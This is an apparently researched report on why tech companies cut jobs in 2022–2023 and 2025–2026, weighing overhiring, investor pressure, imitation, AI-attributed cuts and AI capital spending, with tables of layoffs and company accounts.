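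On 24 October 2022 Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, published an open letter. According to KVIA's *Meta’s stock falls 17% as its quarterly profit is cut in half*, Altimeter wanted Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, cut annual capital expenditure by at least $5 billion and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Two days later, Meta said it expected to end 2023 with about as many employees as it already had. Its shares fell sharply, and two weeks later it announced the 11,000 layoffs.

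Meta published no new quarterly results in those two weeks, so a further fall in reported revenue can't explain its change of plan. Zuckerberg wrote that the cuts would help Meta reach a more efficient cost structure "than we outlined to investors recently". By the end of 2023, Meta's headcount was 23% below its peak. Its capital expenditure for the year was $28.1 billion, $5.9 billion below the low end of the range it had forecast in October 2022. Both reductions were close to what Altimeter had asked for.

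Still, Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so Altimeter could not force him to act. He also ignored its demand on the metaverse, and in February 2024 Meta expected losses at Reality Labs to "increase meaningfully". A layoff of 11,000 people probably takes more than two weeks to prepare, so managers may already have been planning it when Meta gave its October forecast. Investors seem to have affected the timing and size of the cuts more than the judgment that Meta had become too expensive to run.

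A weaker version of the argument is that companies cut jobs because share prices rise when they do. Salesforce's shares rose more than 3% on the day it announced its cuts (Robison, 2023, *Slack CEO says ‘relatively generous’ severance packages give him ‘some comfort’*). Meta's rose modestly, though DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff* put them at about $100, down from more than $300 a year earlier. In an article reposted by Low (2024), Roger Lee of Layoffs.fyi said Wall Street was "almost" rewarding tech companies for their cost discipline, which might encourage others to follow.

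Small one-day share gains are weak evidence, since they also depend on the rest of the market and on what investors already expected. They are consistent with overhiring, because a company's shares should rise when it announces job cuts if it has too many employees.

### Imitation

Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, rejects most of the economic explanation. He described the tech layoffs in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why “Copycat” Layoffs Won’t Help Tech Companies* as mostly "social contagion", with companies copying one another almost mindlessly. The Week quoted him as saying that companies lay people off because "everybody else is doing it".

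He starts from the fact that the companies could afford to keep their staff. The Atlantic's *Why Are Layoffs Contagious?* pointed out that Meta made $23 billion in profit in 2022 and Microsoft more than $70 billion, and concluded that they chose to cut jobs because other tech companies were doing the same. Meta's share buybacks support the first part of that conclusion, that the cuts were a choice. It spent $27.9 billion buying back its own shares in 2022, and in February 2023 its board authorised another $40 billion.

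Pfeffer also has some direct evidence of copying. Elezea's *Layoffs are an instance of social contagion* (2023) quotes him saying that people told him they knew layoffs were harmful, but their boards were asking why they weren't cutting jobs when everyone else was. Imitation could plausibly work this way, and it overlaps with investor pressure because boards answer to shareholders. But Pfeffer was recalling private conversations, with no indication of how many companies they involved.

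Four of the largest companies announced cuts within 17 days in January 2023, which also fits the idea that companies copied one another. However, they had all experienced the same rise in interest rates and change in demand, and January is a natural time for such decisions. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, said the company's cuts came out of its annual planning for 2023, which had begun before the other companies' January announcements.

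The size of the cuts fits better with overhiring than with companies copying one another. Meta's headcount had grown by 94%, and it cut 13% of its staff in November. Salesforce had grown by 67% and cut 10%, and Microsoft had grown by 36% and cut less than 5%. The cuts were nearly proportional to the earlier growth. Three companies are too few to prove a rule, but copying alone would give no reason to expect this pattern.

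Overhiring and imitation can both explain the cuts. A company may know for months that it has too many employees but wait to act until others do, because a layoff attracts less blame when it is one of many. Imitation would then explain why so many cuts came in the same few weeks, while the earlier hiring determined how many people each company had to spare. Imitation explains less about the start-ups that began cutting in early 2022, before any large company had done so, but the loss of cheap funding is enough to explain those cuts.

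## What did companies cut in 2025–2026, and what reasons did they give?

The chief executives who announced layoffs in the winter of 2022–2023 mostly told staff that they had hired for a boom that was now over. In 2025 and 2026, executives gave more varied reasons. Some wrote that AI now does part of the work. Others said they needed money for AI or had too many layers of management, and a few conceded that they had hired too many people earlier. Many gave two or three of these reasons.

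### The main cuts

Several companies published their full explanations for the cuts. Amazon (2026) and the software company Atlassian (2026) posted their staff memos online. Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi (2026), did the same with *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, and Cloudflare's founders, Prince and Zatlyn, with *Building for the future*. Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, gave his explanation in the company's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. These documents are partly advertising, because customers and shareholders read them too.

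| Company | When | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason, quoted where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May and July 2025 | about 15,000 | about 7% | "success in a dynamic marketplace" |
| Salesforce | by September 2025 | about 4,000 | 44% of support staff | "I need less heads" |
| Amazon | October 2025 | about 14,000 | about 1% | fewer layers, less bureaucracy and, in part, AI |
| Amazon | January 2026 | about 16,000 | about 1% | "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy" |
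| Block | February 2026 | over 4,000 | over 40% | "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" |
| Atlassian | March 2026 | about 1,600 | 10% | "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" |
| Oracle | year to May 2026 | 21,000 (net) | 13% | "adoption and deployment of AI technologies", among others |
| Coinbase | May 2026 | about 700 | 14% | "to be lean, fast, and AI-native" |
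| Cloudflare | May 2026 | over 1,100 | about 20% | preparing for "the agentic AI era" |
| Meta | May 2026 | about 8,000 | 10% | "to offset the other investments we're making" |
| Intuit | May 2026 | about 3,000 | 17% | "nothing to do with AI" |
| Monday.com | July 2026 | just over 600 | 20% | a leaner, more focused company |
| Uber | September 2026 | 3,300 to 3,700 | 10% | "removing layers, simplifying team structures" |
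| Flock Safety | December 2026 | over 350 | 28% | "the most challenging" year |

Amazon's percentages are low because they are shares of its whole workforce, including warehouse workers. It cut about 30,000 jobs in its two rounds, according to DW, slightly more than the 27,000 it cut in 2022 and 2023.

The Oracle figure is a fall in headcount, so the number of layoffs may have been higher or lower. Oracle's workforce shrank from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to 31 May, according to its annual report (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Layoffs must account for much of the fall, because the company spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, up from $374 million a year earlier. Press estimates in March had ranged from 10,000 to 30,000, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*. Layoffs.fyi seems to have lowered its entry for Oracle, probably because of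 the annual report.

Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its workforce but didn't say how many jobs that was, and news reports gave different totals. Sriram's *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID* put the number at about 3,300. CBS News' *Uber to shed 10% of workers as it moves to cut costs* (2026) put it at roughly 3,400, based on the headcount at the end of 2025. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) reported about 36,600 employees at the end of June, and 10% of that is nearly 3,700.

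Microsoft also offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 people, or 7% of its US staff, in April 2026, The American Bazaar reported, citing Bloomberg. That figure counts everyone eligible for the offer, not just those who left. The company then laid off about 4,800 people in July.

In late July, *Monday.com і ще 20 ІТ компаній* (Сизов, 2026) summarised a Financial Times analysis which found that Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had made almost 50,000 of the nearly 140,000 job cuts at US tech companies since January. The 2026 figures above for those four companies add up to 49,800, if Oracle's entire fall in headcount counts as job cuts.

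The most recent cut in the table is at Flock Safety, which makes licence-plate cameras for police forces. It followed a voluntary reduction of 18% in October, according to *Flock layoffs follow ‘the most challenging’ year, say its co-founders* (Constantin, 2026).

### AI now does the work

Dorsey made the boldest case of this kind. He wrote that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools could "do more and do it better", and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's gross profit had just risen 17% for the year, and he raised its 2026 forecast in the same letter.

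Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, was more cautious. She acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term, which suggests that the AI tools could not yet do everything the departing 4,000 had done. She also said that management had considered a series of smaller cuts but preferred one large restructuring, partly to protect morale. The large cut also fitted where she and Dorsey thought the world was heading, so its size reflects a forecast about AI as well as what AI could do in February.

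Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said in a 2025 podcast that the company had cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said it needed fewer "heads" because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) now handled many of the enquiries. Salesforce later said it had moved hundreds of these people to other jobs, so not all 4,000 were layoffs. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) repeated Benioff's remark when the company announced a further cut in August 2026.

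At Cloudflare, Prince and Zatlyn wrote that use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months and that employees ran thousands of agent sessions a day. Those figures don't show how much work the AI completed or whether the company needed fewer employees.

Oracle attributed some of its job cuts to AI in its annual report, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* quotes the report as saying that AI adoption had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Oracle also cited management changes, product transitions, performance issues and shifts in strategy, without saying how many cuts each reason accounted for. Its statement about AI would therefore be true even if AI had replaced only a few hundred people.

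### Money must move to AI

A company that cuts jobs to pay for AI does not have to show that AI can do the work of the employees it lays off. Meta gave this reason when its head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told staff that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making". She did not specify which investments, but Fortune (2026) took her to mean Meta's record spending on AI.

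Gale sent the memo on 23 April, four weeks before the layoffs. According to the copy in Business Today (2026), she wrote that she would normally have settled more details first, but the plan had leaked. Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* reported that when the cuts took place, Zuckerberg repeated the phrase about other investments and said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

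Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, was more explicit about its reasons. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote that the savings would go to AI and to selling to large companies, and would bring Atlassian closer to steady profits. The savings take a while to arrive because the layoffs themselves cost $225 million to $236 million, or more than $140,000 per job, according to CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales*.

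### Too many layers

Amazon and Uber both attributed their cuts to how their companies were organised. Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, described the January cuts as the rest of a reorganisation that many teams had finished in October.

Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber's revenue had nearly tripled in a little over five years and that the growth had added layers, duplicate teams and unclear ownership. In surveys, employees had complained that too much work needed coordination between teams. Uber therefore removed jobs that consisted mainly of coordination and nearly halved the number of "micro-teams", in which a manager has only one or two direct reports. It also merged three delivery operations teams and told most remote employees to move to an office.

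A chief executive could have written nearly all of this in 2015. But Khosrowshahi also said Uber would reinvest the savings in growth, innovation and future capabilities, and he mentioned self-driving vehicles among its plans. Sriram connected the cuts to competition from robotaxis. So Uber was also moving money towards technology, although Khosrowshahi never gave AI as a reason for the layoffs.

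### Earlier hiring went too far

Dorsey did not blame overhiring in his letter to shareholders, but he conceded it in a follow-up post on X. Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul* quotes him as writing that Block "over-hired during covid" because he had built separate organisations for its two main products, Square and Cash App. He said the company had corrected this in mid-2024 and that critics were overlooking the more complex businesses, such as lending, that it had since taken on.

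The Decoder suspected at least some AI washing. It cites an X user's count that Block grew from 3,900 employees at the end of 2019 to 12,500 at the end of 2022, and notes that the company had already capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023. Block still had over 10,000 employees before the February layoffs, so Dorsey's 2024 correction may have addressed the duplicate structure more than the number of people. With the cut to just under 6,000, Block's total reduction since 2022 equals about three-quarters of the jobs it added in the boom, compared with just under half at Meta by the end of 2023. That is a lot for a correction alone, but Block is still about 50% larger than it was before the pandemic.

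Outsiders have been more willing than chief executives to blame overhiring. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that "every large company is overstaffed", many of them by 75%, and that AI now gave them a "silver bullet excuse", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune quotes no evidence from him for the 75% figure. He has invested heavily in AI companies, so one might have expected him to credit AI with more of the layoffs.

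The Financial Times analysis found that companies that named AI as a factor in their cuts trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10% over the next 30 trading days, so if AI is an excuse aimed at investors, it hasn't worked well. However, many of these companies sell software, and investors were already avoiding software shares for fear that AI would make the products obsolete. The poor returns may reflect that fear rather than disbelief in the companies' explanation.

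### One memo, line by line

Brian Armstrong's 5 May 2026 email to staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how closely these reasons can be linked. Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026) reprints it in full.

Armstrong first cites the market, writing that Coinbase has plenty of capital but that "we're currently in a down market and need to adjust our cost structure now". This reason is cyclical and unrelated to AI, and he had given it before. When Coinbase cut 18% of its staff in June 2022, he told employees that costs mattered in a downturn and that the company had grown too quickly.

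Armstrong's next reason is AI. He says he has watched engineers use it "to ship in days what used to take a team weeks", that staff without technical jobs now release working code, and that "many of our workflows are being automated". He claims that AI is doing the work, but he relies on his own observation and describes automation that is still in progress. He does not say which of the 700 jobs AI had made unnecessary.

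He then writes, "The biggest risk now is not taking action," and says Coinbase is "adjusting early" to rebuild itself around AI. This is a reason to cut jobs before the productivity gains have fully arrived. It is hard to test because a company that acts early can't yet point to results.

Armstrong's first practical change is to limit Coinbase's hierarchy to five layers below himself and the chief operating officer. He says leaders may have 15 or more direct reports. He argues that layers slow decisions and create a "coordination tax", which would be just as true without AI. In the same paragraph, he adds that fewer layers will also cost less, which relates to his earlier point about the downturn.

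He also rules out "pure managers" and plans small teams built around people who can direct many AI agents. Some teams may be one person who does the engineering, design and product management. He describes this as an experiment, so he could not yet have known how many people the new teams would need.

Armstrong does not mention overhiring this time or say that Coinbase needs the money for AI. He also does not say how many of the 700 jobs Coinbase would have kept in a better market. Fortune (2026) called the flatter structure the main motive and the crypto downturn a partial one, although Armstrong himself put the market first.

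*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025, last updated in October 2026) puts the number of employees affected by such layoffs in 2026 at more than 170,000, far more than all the tech layoffs on Layoffs.fyi by early September. The list may include companies outside tech, but one would also expect a total that high if it counted a whole layoff whenever an employer gave AI as one of several reasons.

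### Companies that denied it or changed their account

Amazon gave shifting reasons for its job cuts. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that AI would reduce the number of office jobs, and in October the company cut 14,000 of them. *Amazon to cut about 14,000 corporate roles in latest cost-cutting drive* reported that the company's memo stressed reducing management layers and bureaucracy. But Amazon also attributed the cuts partly to AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*.

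Jassy revised that account a few days later, according to Briefly's *Amazon slashes 16,000 corporate roles in latest phase of a broader reset*. He told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to the company's culture. Galetti's January memo did not mention AI.

These statements don't necessarily conflict. Jassy may have expected AI to replace office staff eventually but believed it had not done so yet, and this round may have been meant to flatten the organization. Still, anyone classifying the October layoffs from the first announcement would have labeled them AI-attributed, but not if they had waited a week.

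Cannon-Brookes seemed to change his mind about Atlassian's staffing needs. He had earlier predicted that the company would employ more engineers in five years, not fewer, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. In consecutive paragraphs of the March memo, he denied that AI was replacing people but said it would be "disingenuous" to pretend that AI did not change the skills Atlassian needed or the number of jobs in some areas.

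Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January, as investors worried that AI agents could replace the kind of software it sells. Cannon-Brookes alluded to this pressure when he wrote that the standard for software companies had risen. AI can therefore contribute to layoffs by threatening a company's product, even if it does none of the employees' work. Companies don't usually give this reason in their layoff memos.

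At Monday.com, another maker of work-management software, co-founder Eran Zinman told staff that the company was not cutting jobs to save money or to replace people with AI, Сизов reports. He described the layoffs as a way to fit the organisation to its new AI-based strategy. Intuit's Sasan Goodarzi denied that his company's layoffs had any link to AI.

Prince and Zatlyn called Cloudflare's layoffs "not a cost-cutting exercise", and the severance terms support them in the short run. Departing employees receive their full base pay until the end of 2026, almost eight months, so the company saves little on salaries this year. It will save all of those salaries from January 2027 unless it hires replacements.

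### Oracle's cuts in India

Some of Oracle's heaviest job cuts were in India, where it employs many engineers and support staff. Business Today (2026) cites reports that the company cut more than 12,000 jobs there over the year. About 92,000 of its remaining 141,000 employees work outside the United States, according to Engadget.

If those reports are right, India's losses equal 57% of Oracle's net fall in headcount. India's share of layoffs could be lower, because hiring elsewhere would have offset some layoffs in the net figure. Even if Oracle laid off 30,000 people, the highest March estimate, India would account for 40%.

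Job losses in India started before the large cuts of spring 2026. Eurofound, the EU agency that records large restructurings, lists a September 2025 plan by Oracle to cut more than 3,000 jobs worldwide. The plan affected India, the United States, Canada, the Philippines and Romania. It included engineers in Oracle's cloud infrastructure division, which the company's AI investment was meant to expand.

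Business Today reports that Oracle also withdrew job offers to students at the Indian Institutes of Technology and the National Institutes of Technology, which are among India's most selective engineering colleges. Oracle's fall in headcount does not include these students because they had never started work.

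## Why did profitable companies cut staff while spending more on AI?

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were growing quickly when they cut jobs in 2026, and none of them needed the savings to stay in business. The savings were also far too small to pay for their new data centres. At best, the cuts could slow the fall in profit margins as the companies recorded the cost of those data centres in their accounts.

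### The accounts in the quarter of a cut

For each wave, the table shows Meta and Amazon in a quarter when they made large cuts. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax.

| Company | Quarter | Revenue growth | Operating margin | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | October–December 2022 | −4% | 20% | $9.2 billion |
| Meta | April–June 2026 | +28% | 31% | $31.1 billion |
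| Amazon | January–March 2023 | +9% | 4% | about $14 billion |
| Amazon | January–March 2026 | +17% | 13% | about $37 billion |

The 2026 figures come from Meta (2026) and, for Amazon's growth and margin, MarketBeat. Amazon's capital expenditure is a quarterly average for the year to March, calculated from its reported cash flows.

One-off charges exaggerate the change in Meta's margin. Excluding them, the margin would have been 33% in late 2022, when Meta recorded $4.2 billion of restructuring charges, and 37% in the second quarter of 2026, when it recorded severance and legal charges. The two quarters differ much more in growth than in underlying profitability. Meta's margin was 41% in the first quarter of 2026, when it planned the May layoffs.

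Microsoft and Alphabet were growing and profitable when they made large cuts in the first wave. In the first quarter of 2023, Microsoft's revenue grew 7% and its operating margin was 42%, while Alphabet's revenue grew 3% and its margin was 25%. Microsoft has since become much more profitable. It earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, and still cut jobs in July. Alphabet is not among the companies that made the largest cuts in 2026.

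Capital expenditure has changed more than anything else. In the first quarter of 2023, Microsoft spent $7.8 billion and Alphabet spent $6.3 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its total for the four companies implies about $45 billion for Microsoft.

In the first wave, Meta cut construction as well as staff, lowering its planned capital expenditure for 2023 from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Meta trims 2023 data center construction plans*. In 2026, by contrast, Meta raised its spending plan for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion six days after telling staff about the May layoffs.

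The four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to about $725 billion in the spring, and stood at $720–740 billion in October. Rivalry explains part of the increase. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* quotes a Wall Street Journal article that describes the companies as playing "a game of chicken", each trying to outspend the others in a race it thinks it must not lose.

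### How a data centre becomes an expense

Companies pay for a data centre within a year or two but deduct its cost from profit over many years, in annual amounts called depreciation.

According to Alphabet's accounts, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose a company spends $100 billion in cash in the same proportions and its data centres last 25 years on average. Each year it deducts $10.8 billion for the equipment and $1.4 billion for the data centres, so the spending lowers its annual profit by only about $12 billion.

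If the company spends another $100 billion in each of the next two years, annual depreciation rises to about $37 billion, and most of it continues for years after construction stops. Managers can't do much about the depreciation on servers they have already bought. If they have promised investors a certain profit, they have to cut costs they can still change, and payroll is one of the largest.

In October 2025, Meta told investors that infrastructure would be the main reason its costs rose in 2026, followed by employee pay. It also promised higher operating profit in 2026 than in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its depreciation was $6.4 billion, up 46% from a year earlier, and its total costs were growing about twice as fast as revenue.

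Free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure, shows the strain sooner because the spending is deducted immediately. Meta's fell from $8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $784 million a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 it was −$2.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

### What 8,000 salaries pay for

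Meta has not published how much it expects to save from the May layoffs. If each of the 8,000 employees cost $400,000 to $500,000 a year, including shares and benefits, Meta would save $3.2 billion to $4 billion a year. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, estimated $3 billion, according to an Investor's Business Daily article reproduced by IEEE ComSoc.

That saving is 2% to 3% of the $145 billion at the top of Meta's spending plan. A year's savings would pay for eight to eleven days of capital expenditure at Meta's third-quarter rate. In April, Meta raised the plan by $10 billion at the midpoint, at least two and a half times the saving. Even if Meta dismissed all of its roughly 78,000 employees, it would save $31 billion to $39 billion on the same assumptions, about a quarter of the planned spending.

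Amazon's job cuts would also cover only a small part of its capital spending. If the 30,000 jobs it cut in October and January cost $200,000 to $300,000 each a year, it saves $6 billion to $9 billion annually. It plans to spend about $220 billion on capital expenditure in 2026.

The savings look more useful when compared with depreciation, since both recur every year. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 in the same proportions as Alphabet, its annual depreciation will rise by about $17 billion. The layoffs would offset about a fifth of that and add 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points to Meta's operating margin, based on the $253.9 billion of revenue that analysts expected for 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). That gain matters to a finance chief, although the $1.18 billion Meta spent on severance cancels out about the first four months of savings.

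Meta's total payroll probably didn't shrink. In the first half of 2026 it recorded $13.7 billion in share-based pay, up from $9.0 billion a year earlier, although it had slightly fewer employees. That $4.7 billion increase in six months is more than the layoffs would save in a year. Some of it may relate to the layoffs themselves, but competition for AI researchers is a likelier cause. In April, The Information called this an "employee replacement" phase and noted that companies had used earlier big layoffs to replace staff with more specialised and possibly more expensive people.

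Zuckerberg told employees that Meta had two main costs, people and computing infrastructure, and that spending more on one left less for the other. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts job cuts, said something similar about employers generally. Whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, he said, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Both are right that money is moving from staff to AI. But Meta's savings from the layoffs are so small relative to its AI spending that the company could have kept those workers and still built nearly everything it planned.

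### How share prices moved

Share prices mostly rose after cuts in the first wave. Alphabet's gained about 5% on the day it announced its layoffs in January 2023, more than Salesforce's had, while Microsoft's fell about 2%. Meta's jumped 23% on 2 February 2023, the day after Zuckerberg announced a "year of efficiency". Job cuts were only part of the reason, since Meta had also lowered its forecasts for total costs and capital expenditure and announced the $40 billion share buyback.

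Investors' reactions in 2026 were more mixed. Block's shares rose more than 20% after it announced its layoffs. Pinterest's shares slumped when it announced AI-focused layoffs in January, and analysts at RBC Capital said investors saw the cuts as a sign that revenue would disappoint. Meta's shares slipped on the day it told staff about the May layoffs and fell further the following week, when it raised its spending plan.

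Investors in the largest companies now seem to care more about capital expenditure than about layoffs. Meta's shares plunged in October 2025 when Zuckerberg said the company would spend even more on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). They fell again after its second-quarter results in July 2026, and analysts lowered their profit forecasts because of AI costs. A saving of $3 billion or $4 billion can't reassure investors who are worried about $140 billion in spending. Mahaney also expected Meta to reinvest the savings, in which case shareholders would not receive them for years, if ever.

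As in the first wave, one-day share gains are weak evidence about why a company cut jobs. They don't show that AI can do the work of the people who left, and other news can come out on the same day. Block raised its profit forecast the day it announced its cuts, which probably explains some of the 20% gain. Meta's April announcement is a cleaner test because it came six days before its results, but the plan had leaked, so investors may already have reacted to it.

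### The AI layoff trap

Competition could also push companies to replace more workers than is good for the companies themselves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. A company that replaces workers keeps all of the savings, but because workers are also customers, their lost spending hurts every company in the industry.

The model has *N* identical companies in one industry. Each has the same number of tasks, and one worker does each task for a wage *w*. AI can do the same task at a lower cost *c*, which saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The easiest tasks come first, and the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily with each further task, at a rate *k*. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of their pay through new work or benefits.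 Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The companies share that loss equally, so the one that automated the task loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost more than the company would gain from it, which happens when the automated share of its tasks reaches (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the companies together maximised their total profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of companies and is zero if there is only one.

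In one of the paper's numerical examples, scaled here to a wage of $100 per task, AI does each task for $30 and saves $70. Workers spend half of their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. Each of the seven companies bears $5 of that loss. The integration cost rises from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Each company automates 65% of its tasks, the point where the integration cost equals its $65 gain from automating one more task ($70 − $5). If the companies acted together, they would stop at 35%. Their profit per task would then be about $6.10 higher than with no automation, compared with about $1.60 higher when they compete. Workers are also worse off under competition, because more of them lose their jobs.

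No company would gain by holding back alone, because it would give up its own savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. An agreement to hold back would fail because each company would profit by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be $30, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. A universal basic income would help workers but leave the companies' choices unchanged, because it adds the same amount to demand however much any company automates.

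The argument follows from its assumptions, but they fit the largest tech companies poorly. Meta earns its money from advertisers around the world, and 8,000 former employees buy almost none of that advertising. For Meta, *ℓ* is therefore close to zero, and so is the excess automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the worst effects in industries with many competitors, not among dominant tech companies. The model also assumes that companies pay for AI task by task, so it can't explain why they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars up front on data centres.

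The result also depends on what happens to the workers. If they move to better-paid jobs, *η* is greater than 1 and companies automate too little instead of too much. The paper argues that this is unlikely because past layoffs have caused large, lasting losses of earnings. But it covers a single period, and *η* could rise later as people retrain.

The paper suggests looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, since cheaper production should normally raise profits. Meta's operating profit did fall in the second and third quarters of 2026, but it would have risen in both without legal charges, and revenue grew by more than 25%. Those figures show no sign of lost demand. The paper acknowledges that job losses have not yet reached the scale at which the effect should be visible, so for now it describes a risk and does not explain the layoffs of 2025 and 2026.

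### How strong are the strong companies?

Some of the companies that cut jobs in 2026 were under financial pressure, and their reasons for cutting costs would have been familiar in 2022. Snap, which owns Snapchat, had consistently made operating losses and still employed 65% more people than before the pandemic. Coinbase was facing a falling cryptocurrency market. Oracle was profitable, but analysts expected its free cash flow to be negative for three fiscal years, and its revenue per employee was well below Microsoft's.

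Even the largest companies have less spare cash than their profits suggest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Amazon also had negative free cash flow in the year to March 2023, when it was cutting 27,000 jobs.

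Amazon's net profit is also a poor measure of its financial strength. It reported $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. But that included $53.4 billion in pre-tax gains, mostly from its investments in the AI developer Anthropic. Such gains come from a rise in the investments' value and don't provide cash for salaries or servers unless Amazon sells some of its holdings.

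Meta has borrowed heavily to keep building. Its long-term debt rose from $9.9 billion at the end of 2022 to $83.7 billion by June 2026, including almost $25 billion raised that quarter. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. But it still had $90 billion in cash and securities, more than its long-term debt. Meta is now under financial pressure because it has chosen to build so much, whereas in 2022 its revenue was shrinking.

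Investors became more worried in October 2026. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reported that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its quarterly results, and that Meta's shares fell about 10% in the week or so after its results. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this fall partly to AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

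The advertising businesses that pay for the data centres had also started growing more slowly. Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its lowest rate in five quarters. Amazon's grew 11%, the least since it began reporting the figure separately in 2022. Cloud computing, which earns money directly from the new data centres, was doing much better, and revenue from Microsoft's Azure rose 48%. The spending may therefore pay for itself, but Alphabet has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases and would find it hard to stop if demand fell.

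The large cuts at Amazon, Block, Oracle and Meta came months before the October sell-off, so it can't explain them, but it could affect the next ones. Across all US industries, employers have now blamed market and economic conditions for 130,531 of the cuts they announced in 2026, more than they have blamed on AI, according to Lichtenberg.

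## Are middle managers cut more than before?

The evidence so far suggests that they are not. Tech companies were already trying to cut middle managers in 2023, and most of the recorded fall in their numbers came before the 2025–2026 layoffs began. In the 2025–2026 layoffs where job titles are public, managers seem to have lost their jobs at roughly the average rate, and software engineers were the largest group of those laid off.

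### Managers were already the target in 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and wrote that month that it seemed to have ten people "managing" for every one person coding. On Meta's earnings call of 1 February 2023, Zuckerberg called 2023 the company's "year of efficiency" and said he would remove some layers of management. In *Middle managers, beware*, Constantz and Love (2023) described middle managers as a clear target across Silicon Valley. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was asking many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave, a process known inside the company as "flattening".

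Google's head of human resources, Fiona Cicconi, told staff that the company had more than 30,000 managers. Alphabet had just cut 12,000 jobs, or 6% of its workforce, so it must have had about 200,000 employees, at least 15% of them managers. Google once had far fewer managers. Keval Desai, who joined in 2003, told Constantz and Love that directors in product and engineering had 25 to 30 direct reports in the early days, because the company couldn't afford people who were only "human routers of information". But some teams built similar products, and Google fell behind in cloud computing, where customers wanted more organisation. Desai thinks Google spent the next decade reacting to those problems and went to the opposite extreme.

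Amazon also began flattening its management before the second wave. In September 2024 Jassy asked each senior leader's organisation to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He wrote that growth had added managers and layers, and with them "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". His memo mentions generative AI only as a business Amazon was investing in. By early March 2025 Amazon had beaten the target, according to Fortune (2025), more than seven months before the first of its two large layoffs.

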